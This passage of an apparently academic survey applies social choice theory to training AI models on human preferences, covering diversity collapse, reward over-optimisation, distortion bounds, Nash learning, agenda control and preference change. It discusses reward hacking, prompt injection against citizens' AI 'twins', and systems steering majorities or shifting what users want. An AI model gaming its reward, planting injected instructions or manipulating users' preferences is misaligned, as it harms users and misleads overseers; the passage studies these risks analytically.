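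Trained models give less varied answers, but optimising a score is only one of the causes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Two versions kept only 38 and 34 per cent of the original model's variety. The first lost 62 per cent while learning to imitate answers written by two other models, before any training on preferences. Preference training removed another 4 points from that version and 23 from the second. A final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect on average, even though it had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. That stage rewarded answers that a computer could check, so it doesn't directly test human-feedback training, but it shows that real training can stop far short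 of the formula's extreme.

The first version lost more variety on contested topics than on most other tasks, with a 78 per cent loss on one data set. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions helps them predict consensus views but makes them worse at capturing disagreement. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give answers that vary more than the human texts they should resemble. Less variety can also accompany better answers. In the Olmo tests, a judging model chose the trained versions' stories over the original model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

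### When more optimisation makes things worse

The two sets of utilities given earlier for the 55/45 profile lead to the same scores but very different results under optimisation:

| β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Total utility, first case | Total utility, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 94.3 | 50.7 |

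In the first case, where the 45 feel strongly, more optimisation keeps helping. In the second, where the 55 feel strongly, a little optimisation helps by making C rarer, but further optimisation replaces A with B and leaves people worse off than the untrained policy did. The average score rises in both cases, so developers who watch only the score can't tell which case they are in.

Researchers call this rise and fall *over-optimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023, using one fixed reward model in place of human judges and training other reward models on its judgements. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that over-optimisation also occurs when developers train directly on comparisons without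 a reward model, and when a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data. A model with 70 billion parameters acted as the judge, labelling up to 300,000 comparisons used to train much smaller reward models. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

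The logarithm arises because, if the quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of n random answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows like √log n. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. As developers collect more data, the amount of optimisation they can safely allow grows only in proportion to log M.

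This experiment had a single consistent judge, so it measures the loss from limited data, not from disagreement among judges. The penalty may also give less protection than it seems to. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. A policy can then raise its average score by giving the few vastly overrated answers slightly more often, which adds very little KL divergence.

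An imperfect score does not always produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score makes all of them wrong but does not change which answers training favours. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common, as they do in the second case above.

### Why comparisons cannot identify the best answer

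Labels cannot separate these two cases if people always mark the answer they prefer, but people may be less consistent when they barely care. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of her own and chooses x over y with probability

σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))),

where u is her utility, between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply choices track utility. With η = 4.6, someone comparing an ideal answer with a useless one picks the ideal one 99 per cent of the time, while someone who sees a difference of only 0.1 picks the better one 61 per cent of the time.

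These inconsistencies carry information about how strongly people feel. With η = 4.6, A would win only 34 per cent of its comparisons with B in the first case, because the 55 often mark B by chance and the 45 hardly ever mark A. In the second case, A would win 72 per cent. The answer with the higher total utility would now win most of the comparisons in both cases.

The information is incomplete because the sigmoid function flattens out. A difference of 1 is ten times as large as a difference of 0.1, but it moves a person's choices away from 50/50 by only about four times as much (49 percentage points instead of 11). Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 187 value answer x at 1 and answer y at 0, while the other 813 value x at 0 and y at 0.1. Each answer wins half the comparisons. In total, x is worth 187 and y only 81, but a population with these values swapped between x and y would produce the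 same data. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility.

### How large can the loss be?

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced *distortion* in 2006 to measure the welfare a voting rule can lose because it uses only rankings. It is the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the average utility under the rule. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always achieves at least half of what was possible. In ordinary elections, the Borda count and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion.

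In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied the idea to human-feedback training. They assumed that each person's choices follow the formula above, which makes the loss finite however many answers there are. They first considered training with no penalty, where the policy always gives the Borda winner. This policy's distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η².

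Gölz and colleagues also proved that if each person contributes one anonymous comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. The proof extends the example of the 1,000 people by adding 98 more answers that everyone values exactly as they value y. Every comparison still splits evenly, so a rule can find x only by luck and will nearly always produce a total utility of 81 when 187 was possible. With η = 4.6, the exact limit is 2.34, while their best upper bound for the Borda winner is about 5.5.

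The penalty can make standard training much worse. In another example from Gölz and colleagues, annotators nearly always compare answer x or answer y with a third answer, z, which the starting policy almost never gives. The scores of x and y then depend mainly on how each does against z. But the penalty prevents the policy from switching to z, so it has to choose between x and y, which annotators hardly ever compare with each other. They showed that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with η.

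*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, later traced this result to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those the starting policy gives. The paper analysed a version of standard training that limits extreme scores. Without a mismatch, the distortion of this version is proportional to η, the best possible apart from a constant factor. With a mismatch, in a representative range of penalties, the distortion also grows in proportion to the logarithm of the largest mismatch. Standard training is therefore a reasonable way to pursue average utility if annotators compare answers from the policy that developers are about to train, but developers have less assurance if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

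### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One method exactly reaches the limit of about η/2. It is based on the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. The lottery is calculated from the *margin* of each pair of answers, which is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. In an imagined game, two players each choose an answer, and the first player wins the margin between their answers. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing an answer at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

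In the 55/45 profile, A beats both rivals, so the lottery always gives A. In the symmetrical cycle of 99 people, it gives each answer a third of the time. In Condorcet's cycle of 60 voters, B beats C by 24 votes, C beats A by 10 and A beats B by 6. Each answer's probability in a cycle of three is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A, which Condorcet's own method ranked last, gets 60 per cent, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent.

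The welfare guarantee follows from how choices exaggerate weak preferences. With η = 4.6, the weakest preferences count up to 2.34 times as much, per unit of utility, as the strongest. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with every answer, including the one with the highest average utility. Even if all the lottery's support came from weak preferences and all the opposition from strong ones, the best answer could be at most 2.34 times as good. A Borda winner may lose most of its comparisons with the best answer, because its score only measures how it does against an average rival. The proof for Borda therefore has to compare both answers with that average rival and allow for the exaggeration twice, which gives a bound of 2.34².

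The 2023 paper *Nash learning from human feedback* introduced a way to apply this idea to language models. Developers train a model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first, so they don't need to give each answer a single score. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that beat those of an opponent, such as a mixture of the current policy and the starting one. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For one prompt and a fixed list of answers, that policy is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Gölz and colleagues proved that the guarantee also holds with such a penalty, when the policy is compared with the best one that stays equally close to the starting policy.

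Nash learning does not prevent preference collapse. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, Nash learning without a penalty gives that answer every time. The guarantee also weakens as η grows, because people who always mark their preferred answer reveal nothing about how much they care. If everyone labels that way in the first case of the 55/45 example, Nash learning gives A, worth 55, while standard training ends up close to B, worth 94.5. In the second case, Nash learning does better, scoring 95.5 against about 50.5 for standard training.

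Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of an answer does not change how a maximal lottery treats the others, but adding a near-copy can. If A and B tie, the lottery may divide its probability between them. If a new wording of A is then added and beats both by a single vote, the lottery gives it all the probability.

When preferences form a cycle, the method is designed to give different answers to people who ask the same question. That may be welcome when someone asks for a poem, but two people with the same legal problem could reasonably object to getting different advice by chance.

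Nash learning is also harder to carry out. A thousand answers need only a thousand scores, but they form 499,500 pairs to compare. For a short list, a computer can calculate the lottery directly, but a language model has to be trained towards it by competing against versions of itself. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a simple form of this training may be unstable, proposed a stabilised version and tested it on language models.

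### Asking each person for more

The limit of about η/2 comes from having one anonymous comparison per person. Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't help if the rule only counts how often each answer wins, as the Borda count and maximal lotteries do. To get past the limit, a rule has to use the information about which comparisons came from the same person.

Suppose two answers each win half of all comparisons. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. If each person compares the pair twice, indifferent people give the same verdict both times 50 per cent of the time, while, with η = 4.6, people who see the largest possible difference do so 98 per cent of the time. Developers need to tell these cases apart if they want to avoid polarising answers rather than just maximise the total.

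Repeating a question does not settle every case. If the 1,000 people in the earlier example were asked twice, about 305 would choose x both times and about 305 would choose y both times, so the two answers would still look alike. Asking a third time would separate them, because about 229 people would choose x every time and about 187 would choose y every time. These figures assume that people judge afresh each time, but many would remember their first answer and repeat it.

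Other methods ask each person about different pairs and rely on assumptions about how her preferences fit together. Halpern and colleagues describe results for people whose utility from an answer is a weighted sum of its known features. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to determine how many people hold each set of weights, and developers can then pursue whichever measure of welfare they choose. The time someone takes to decide can also indicate how strongly she feels.

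Another possibility is to ask people to choose the best of three answers. Suppose two answers are so alike that anyone who values one highly also values the other highly, while opinions of the third are unrelated. If each answer wins half its pairwise comparisons, those results don't reveal the connection. But when people choose among all three, the third answer wins about half the time and the other two about a quarter each. If opinions of all three were unrelated and equally varied, each would win a third of the time.

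In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved that infinitely many populations fit the same pairwise data, but that best-of-three choices reveal both the average utilities and all such connections, up to a choice of zero and scale. They assume that utilities in the population follow a joint normal distribution. That distribution is symmetrical, so whichever of two answers a majority prefers also has the higher average utility. The assumption excludes populations like the 1,000 people above, in which a small group cares a great deal and a large group cares a little.

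## What changes when the machine writes the options and never stops deciding?

Whoever chooses the options and the order of the votes can often lead a majority to almost any result. A system that can easily write and test proposals would escape several of the limits on people in that position. If it also goes on deciding for years, some of its users will turn out to have been wrong about the facts, users will disagree about how much the future matters, and some will change their minds because of what the system does. Most of social choice theory avoids these problems by assuming a fixed list of options and a single profile of preferences.

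### Leading a majority anywhere

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara divide 100 units of money by majority vote, and each cares only about her or his own share. They start with a nearly equal division, and someone proposes four changes in turn:

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | – |
| First vote | 0 | 50 | 50 | Bob and Cara |
| Second vote | 49 | 51 | 0 | Ann and Bob |
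| Third vote | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ann and Cara |
| Fourth vote | 97 | 3 | 0 | Ann and Bob |

Two of the three people gain from every change, yet Ann ends up with almost everything. A fifth vote could throw away three units and leave everyone with one unit less than at the start, because Bob and Cara both prefer 33, 32 and 32 to the last row.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such paths are normal when options differ in two or more ways. He assumed that each voter has a favourite point in a space of options and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Unless some option is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this to much more general preferences.

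An unbeaten option is very rare. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains why using geometry. An odd number of voters each have a favourite point on a plane. An option is unbeaten only if it lies on every line that leaves no more than half of these points on either side. If three voters' favourite points form a triangle, each side of the triangle is such a line. No point lies on all three sides, so every option can be beaten.

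### What usually prevents this

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that real legislatures don't behave this way. They pass laws fairly quickly and then leave them alone for a long time, as LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) recounts. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle gave the most influential explanation, which was based on legislatures' rules. For example, a committee that may consider only one issue at a time often chooses along a single line, where the median member's favourite is stable.

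William Riker objected in 1980 that a majority could also vote to change the rules, so the instability might move to the rules themselves. But changing the rules often requires more than a simple majority, and members who try and fail may suffer for it. Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability*, distinguish cycles in people's preferences from cycles in their votes. Legislators may have cyclical preferences for decades without anyone making the proposals that would make their votes cycle.

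A common rule requires the last vote to be between the surviving proposal and the status quo. The proposal giving Ann 97 units would then lose to the original division by two votes to one. The most she could get, in whole units, is 66, by offering Bob 34 and Cara nothing.

The agenda setter may also need many votes to move the outcome far. Feld and colleagues show this using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that meets all the dividing lines described above. One vote can move the outcome at most two radii further from the yolk's centre. If the radius is 1 and the current option is 2 from the centre, reaching an option 30 from the centre takes at least 14 votes, on proposals that jump back and forth across the centre. A rule against large changes makes this much harder. If a proposal may lie no more than 6 from the current option, one vote can increase the distance from the centre by at most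 about 0.6 when the current option is 10 away, and by only 0.2 when it is 30 away. Two votes are enough to reach any option closer to the centre than the current one. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, so the agenda setter would usually have much less freedom than McKelvey's theorem suggests. The agenda setter would also need to know everybody's preferences, and voters would have to support proposals that they only barely prefer.

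Bob would not have voted for the second change if he had seen where it led. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead limit the agenda setter's power if the setter has to announce all the proposals in advance. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, proved that foresight often fails to protect voters from a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote.

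Their reasoning works like this for a division of money. A setter and three voters have 25 units each. The setter can't vote but may make three proposals in whole units, and a majority of the voters decides on each one. The divisions below list the setter's share first:

| Round | Current division | Proposal | Final division if it passes | Final division if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 48, 0, 26, 26 | 97, 2, 1, 0 | 72, 1, 0, 27 |
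| 2 | 48, 0, 26, 26 | 72, 1, 0, 27 | 97, 2, 1, 0 | 72, 1, 0, 27 |
| 3 | 72, 1, 0, 27 | 97, 2, 1, 0 | 97, 2, 1, 0 | 72, 1, 0, 27 |

In the last round, the setter can always take one voter's whole share and win over the other two with one unit each. The voters know this, so in every round they compare the final divisions. The first two voters support every proposal because each ends up with one more unit if it passes (2 and 1) than if it fails (1 and 0). The first voter therefore begins by voting to give up all 25 of her units.

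Ali and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the agenda setter always gets her favourite outcome if every other option has an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. This condition holds when people divide money, and almost always holds when options differ in at least three ways. A setter who faces a narrower question can therefore gain power by bundling it with other issues, even settled ones. She also needs a deadline, since earlier studies found that she has much less power if the group can reconsider forever.

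### Which of these limits would a machine escape?

These theorems are about committees and legislatures, so applying them to AI is an inference. The inference is strong on the cost of proposals, because a language model can write thousands of them for very little money. A path of 14 votes is therefore no obstacle in itself. A model that predicts people's choices could also supply much of what a human agenda setter doesn't know about their preferences. The system could test each proposal on this model before anybody saw it, and discard those the model predicted would fail.

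Voters' time would still be a limit. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives for public deliberation, explains that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. If representatives did this for them, that limit would disappear too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) suggests that each citizen could have a "digital twin", a model built from her stated preferences, to help her evaluate many policy proposals. The paper also studies prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text that a model will read. An agenda setter could use this to influence the twins directly.

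Standard human-feedback training can't lead people round a cycle while the reward model stays the same, because the model's scores rank all answers in a single order. The danger is greater when developers compare each new version of a system with the current one and release it if most users prefer it. Five such releases could take Ann, Bob and Cara from their first division to the one that is worse for all of them. If nobody deliberately steers the sequence of releases, outcomes probably won't drift far, because majority votes tend to pull them towards the centre. But a company could choose whichever majority-winning version earns it the most money.

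So far the evidence is mostly theoretical or comes from simulations. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated citizens run by a language model elected a tax planner every year by majority vote, after reading each candidate's reasoning and tax schedule. Majorities sometimes exploited minorities, and changing the planner sometimes improved welfare. The simulation shows that language models can reproduce these familiar patterns, but not that a machine can lead real voters to an outcome it chooses.

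AI could also weaken agenda setters. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, point out that people who can state their opinions freely needn't choose from an organiser's list, because a model can turn those opinions into a collective text. This removes the organiser's power to leave an option off the ballot, but the organiser still chooses the model and its instructions, and these influence which of many possible texts it writes.

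Developers could restore some of the old limits. They could require every new version to beat the original as well as its predecessor, which would have stopped Ann at 66 units. The usual training penalty for moving away from the starting policy already works somewhat like a rule against large changes, provided the starting point doesn't move with every release. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure in which each person must choose between proposing and voting. It selects the Condorcet winner in a single round of voting, but there usually isn't one in the cases McKelvey studied.

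A human agenda setter has less power when the group can keep reopening a question before anything takes effect. Reopening questions may not protect people from an AI system that never stops deciding, because a deployed system acts on each decision the day it is made, so in practice every decision has a deadline.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If people disagree, a group could combine their beliefs into one set of probabilities, combine their values into one utility function, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that no such method can, for all beliefs and values, keep any probabilities that everyone shares, respect unanimous preferences between actions, and avoid a dictator.

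Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a joint investment whose payoff depends on whether a law passes. Ann will gain 10 if it passes and lose 20 if it doesn't, and for Bob it is the other way round. Ann thinks the law has a 90 per cent chance of passing and Bob thinks it has a 10 per cent chance, so each expects to gain 7 on average and both want to invest. But together they will lose 10 whatever happens, so a group that adds up their utilities will reject the investment, whichever probability it adopts.

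Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that combining beliefs and values jointly rather than separately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the group's preferences must fit some probabilities and utilities, as each member's do, and must respect every unanimous preference. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, the group can meet both requirements only by adopting one member's preferences.

One response is to ignore unanimity that rests on beliefs that can't all be true. This is reasonable for Ann and Bob's investment, as it was for the two men who both wanted a duel. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proved in 2004 that a group can respect unanimity about actions whose relevant probabilities everyone agrees on only by using a weighted average of people's probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities.

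Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep unanimity and give up fixed weights. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. A robot that maximises the sum of their utilities always cuts the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 and one whole is worth 30. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, because each then expects 27 instead of 20. Critch and Russell proved that no fixed weights produce this policy.

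Their theorem concerns policies that are efficient by each person's own beliefs, which means that no other policy looks better to one person without looking worse to another. A system that follows such a policy must judge what is good for each person using that person's beliefs. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the system has since observed:

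new weight of person i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations).

Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 90 per cent while the other gives it 10 per cent. If the event happens, each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave it, which produces 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. If they give the same probabilities for a second, independent event and it also happens, the weights become about 0.99 and 0.01. People with identical beliefs keep their original weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

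Both people have reason to accept this at the start, because each expects to be proved right. The loser has much less reason to accept it afterwards, when one wrong prediction has left him with a tenth of the influence over everything the system later does, including matters unrelated to the prediction. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such an agreement works only if people are still willing to uphold it once events have settled the bets. Their model also leaves out any control that people keep over the system after building it, which a loser could use to demand new terms. Their main aim was to make shared AI systems attractive enough that nations would not race to build their own, but a nation that had lost most of its influence over a shared system might start building its own anyway.

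People may also object that accurate prediction is a poor reason for giving someone's welfare more weight. Someone with little education or access to information could lose influence over a system that runs a hospital, even though she needs treatment as much as anyone. The theorem shows what follows from respecting every agreement, including those that rest on contradictory beliefs, but not that the result is fair. Anyone who would forbid the duel has already rejected the principle that every agreement should be respected. Critch and Russell suggest studying ways to help people share information before they fix the policy, which would leave them less to bet on.

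### When people disagree about the future

People also differ in how heavily they discount future benefits. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that when such people share the same stream of benefits, any efficient method of combining their utilities that has no dictator will sometimes rank one plan best and then rank another above it when the time comes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. This is true even if each person is perfectly consistent.

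Suppose Ann values a benefit one year away at 90 per cent of an immediate one, and a benefit two years away at 81 per cent. Bob values them at 30 and 9 per cent. On average, the two of them value the first at 60 per cent and the second at 45 per cent. They must choose between a small park worth 10 units to each of them and a better one worth 15 units that will open a year later:

| When they decide | Small park | Better park | Choice |
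|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the small park opens | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 15 × 0.45 = 6.75 | Better park |
| When the small park is ready to open | 10 | 15 × 0.6 = 9 | Small park |

Ann alone would choose the better park both times, and Bob the small one. The group changes its mind because Bob hardly cares about anything two years away, so Ann's view dominates plans for that date. As the date approaches, Bob's view counts for more. In an experiment that Jackson and Yariv published in 2014, participants made such choices on behalf of others. About three quarters favoured the present in this way, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

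A system that recalculates what the group wants every day will therefore keep abandoning its own plans. It could avoid this by sticking to the plan that was best on the first day, but that plan gradually shifts weight from Bob to Ann. After five years, she has 99.6 per cent of the weight and he has 0.4 per cent. Bob had no objection on the first day, when he barely cared about the fifth year, but when that year arrives he cares about it as much as Ann does and has almost no influence over it. Like the loser of a bet, he has a reason to break the agreement.

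### Taking turns

A system that makes many decisions can also be fairer than a single vote. If 60 people always want one kind of music and 40 want another, majority rule gives the 60 their choice every time. In 2020 Martin Lackner proposed *perpetual voting*, a family of rules that take past results into account. One such rule gives each person a credit before every decision. The option whose supporters have the most credits wins, and those supporters together pay 100 credits, going into debt if necessary:

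| Decision | Credits of the 60 | Credits of the 40 | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | The 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | The 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | The 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | The 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | The 60 |

After the fifth decision, both groups are back at zero and the pattern repeats, so each gets its way in proportion to its size.

Repetition can also reveal how strongly people feel, without payments. In 2005, Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes*, which people can save for the decisions that matter most to them. Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that linking many similar, independent decisions can come close to the result a group would reach if everyone were honest. Their method limits how often each person may make each claim. For example, if someone may claim to feel strongly about only 20 of 100 decisions, she has a reason to choose the 20 she cares about most.

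A system that monitors results can correct for bad luck. Hall and colleagues note that engineers can define fairness by what people receive, not just by the decisions made about them. An electricity grid could give a customer priority this month because cloudy weather and cuts left her short last month. Engineers must then decide whether people should have equal chances or equal results, since a fair lottery gives them only equal chances.

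These methods assume that people's disagreements can be divided into many separate decisions of roughly equal importance. A group that wins 40 trivial decisions and loses 60 serious ones has not had its fair share. Taking turns suits choices about music or food deliveries, but not a question about somebody's legal rights. The credit rule also gives people a new way to gain by lying, because someone who expects her favourite to win anyway can save her credits by pretending to support another option.

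### When the system changes what people want

All these theories take people's preferences as an input and assume that the decision doesn't change them. That simplification is reasonable for a committee that meets once, but much less so for a system that talks to people every day and may change what they want.

Suppose 55 people prefer A and 45 prefer B, and living with either option for a year would convert 10 people to it. If the system provides A, 65 people will prefer A after a year. If it provides B, 55 will prefer B. A survey at that point would support whichever option the system had provided. If developers trained the system on such surveys, it could improve its results by making people want what is easy to provide. This is a version of Sen's worry about people who learn to want little.

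*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) calls this kind of influence a *manipulation externality*. In economics, an externality is a side effect on other people that prices don't reflect, such as pollution. An economist can measure the harm from pollution by what its victims would pay to avoid it, but if a system changes somebody's preferences, it changes the standard for measuring the harm. Perrier's definition excludes changes that result from a person's own learning or from public information. That boundary is hard to apply, because a chatbot can influence someone considerably by choosing which true facts to mention. The paper lists the absence of manipulation among the conditions under which markets and transfers could still produce an efficient outcome, but it doesn't measure how often that condition fails.

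*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested several popular families of language models and found that they pushed texts on contested topics in a consistent direction when drafting or improving them. The paper also audited a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of the instructions that X gave the model. A mathematical model and simulations using real data showed that a social network can amplify such biases and shift collective opinion, but the size of the effect on people's opinions is still a prediction.

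Others have tried to write rules for acceptable influence. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) instructs a model that helps people reflect on a policy not to argue for or against it, praise or criticise their position, or try to make them less extreme. These rules restrict how the model influences people, but not how much. Reflection can change people's minds even with a perfectly neutral guide, and this is often welcome.

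*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists ways AI could distort what institutions learn from the public, such as by making people's beliefs more alike or reinforcing those they already hold. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory to model how people could lose the ability to shape collective outcomes as AI makes more decisions. They report that there is no widely accepted measure of this loss.

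The difficulty is partly that every simple standard has an unacceptable result. If a system must serve the preferences people had at the start, it has to ignore what they have learned since. If it must serve the preferences they end up with, successful manipulation counts as good service. If it may act only when people's earlier and later preferences agree, it can do very little for anyone who has changed their mind. Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards in 2024 and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. A better standard would probably have to consider how people changed their minds. Profiles don't record this, so a rule that uses only profiles can't distinguish a preference changed by good evidence from one changed by flattery.

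## Whose preferences are counted, and who decides that?

Every theorem so far takes the list of voters as given. The law determines who can vote in a national election, but for an AI model the developer chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Companies have consulted the public since 2023, but the known effects on released models are small, and the companies have kept the final say. Handing the decision to the public would create a new problem, because majorities that vote on one principle at a time can adopt an inconsistent set of principles.

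### Three choices before the vote

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the developer's decision into three parts: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Social choice theorists have mostly studied aggregation.

The choice of who has standing, meaning whose preferences count, can change the result by itself. Suppose a model has 100 users, who prefer A to B by 55 to 45. If developers also count 20 people who never use the model but live with its effects, and 16 of them prefer B, then B wins by 61 to 59. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go. The passengers save time by going faster, while everyone else gets the extra pollution and has no say. Children raise the same question, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. So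 do animals, future generations (whose number depends on what we decide) and perhaps AI systems, which could outvote everyone else if they were copied enough times.

Measurement is difficult because people's views are inconsistent. An environmentalist may drive fast but believe that people should drive slowly, so a car that follows her driving habits would go faster than one that follows her answers to a questionnaire. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future benefits. The estimated rates ranged from −6 per cent, at which future benefits are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which they are worth nothing. Much of this variation seemed to come from the methods used. Some writers would rather measure what people would want after careful reflection. But reflection led the philosopher David Benatar to conclude that people should stop having children, and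 Baum doubts that this conclusion improved on common sense.

Baum uses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it, as a warning about how preferences are aggregated. A persistent minority taught it obscenities that many others did not want. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this.

Developers can't avoid these choices by putting them to a vote, because somebody has to decide who can vote. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Baum for the same conclusion, that social choice procedures cannot settle these deeper questions. Baum accepts that consultation can still reduce how far developers impose their own views. A developer who writes the objective without consulting anyone also has to decide whether future generations matter.

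### Labellers, users and everyone affected

Developers could count the preferences of the people they pay to label answers, of the people who use the model, or of everyone it affects. The group of paid labelers can be very small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported that they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Users are far more numerous, but counting only users leaves out others the model affects, such as job applicants whose applications an employer uses it to screen.

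The best-known evidence on how much it matters whose preferences are counted is PRISM, a data set that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. Each participant held live conversations with several of 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies. People from different backgrounds raised different topics, and some models ranked several places higher in one region than in another. A developer who used these scores to choose a model could therefore choose a different one depending on where the participants lived.

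In a 2023 study, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The typical mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Training on human feedback had moved some of the models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. Those models are old, and newer ones may lean differently, but the study shows that a small group of labellers may not represent a country well.

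Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample if they know how it differs from the population. If people over 60 make up 10 per cent of the sample and 30 per cent of the public, researchers can give each of them a weight of 3 and everyone else about 0.78. Weighting works only if the over-60s in the sample resemble those outside it, and it can't correct for a group with no members in the sample.

Even a very large sample can leave people out. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to question people in 159 countries and 70 languages, but all of them already used Claude, the company's model. A later Anthropic survey covered 51,993 Americans, including people who had never used AI, and weighted the answers to match the census. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) that 71 per cent wanted regulation and only 15 per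 cent trusted AI companies to manage what they build.

### What a sample can guarantee

Even a random sample covers few of the people and few of the questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models both limits together. Each observation is one randomly chosen person's view on one randomly chosen issue, with important issues more likely to be chosen. A rule must use these observations to choose a collective answer to every issue, including those nobody in the sample considered. It can choose only from a fixed set of candidates, such as the policies training can produce.

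The danger is *overfitting*, which means matching the sample instead of the population. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies each match exactly half of the population's judgments, independently of one another. If developers test them all on the same 100 judgments, the luckiest policy will match about 66 and look much better than it is.

For yes-or-no issues, Qiu uses a standard result from statistical learning theory to show how many observations prevent this. Every candidate's score in the sample will be within ε of its score in the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of observations is at least

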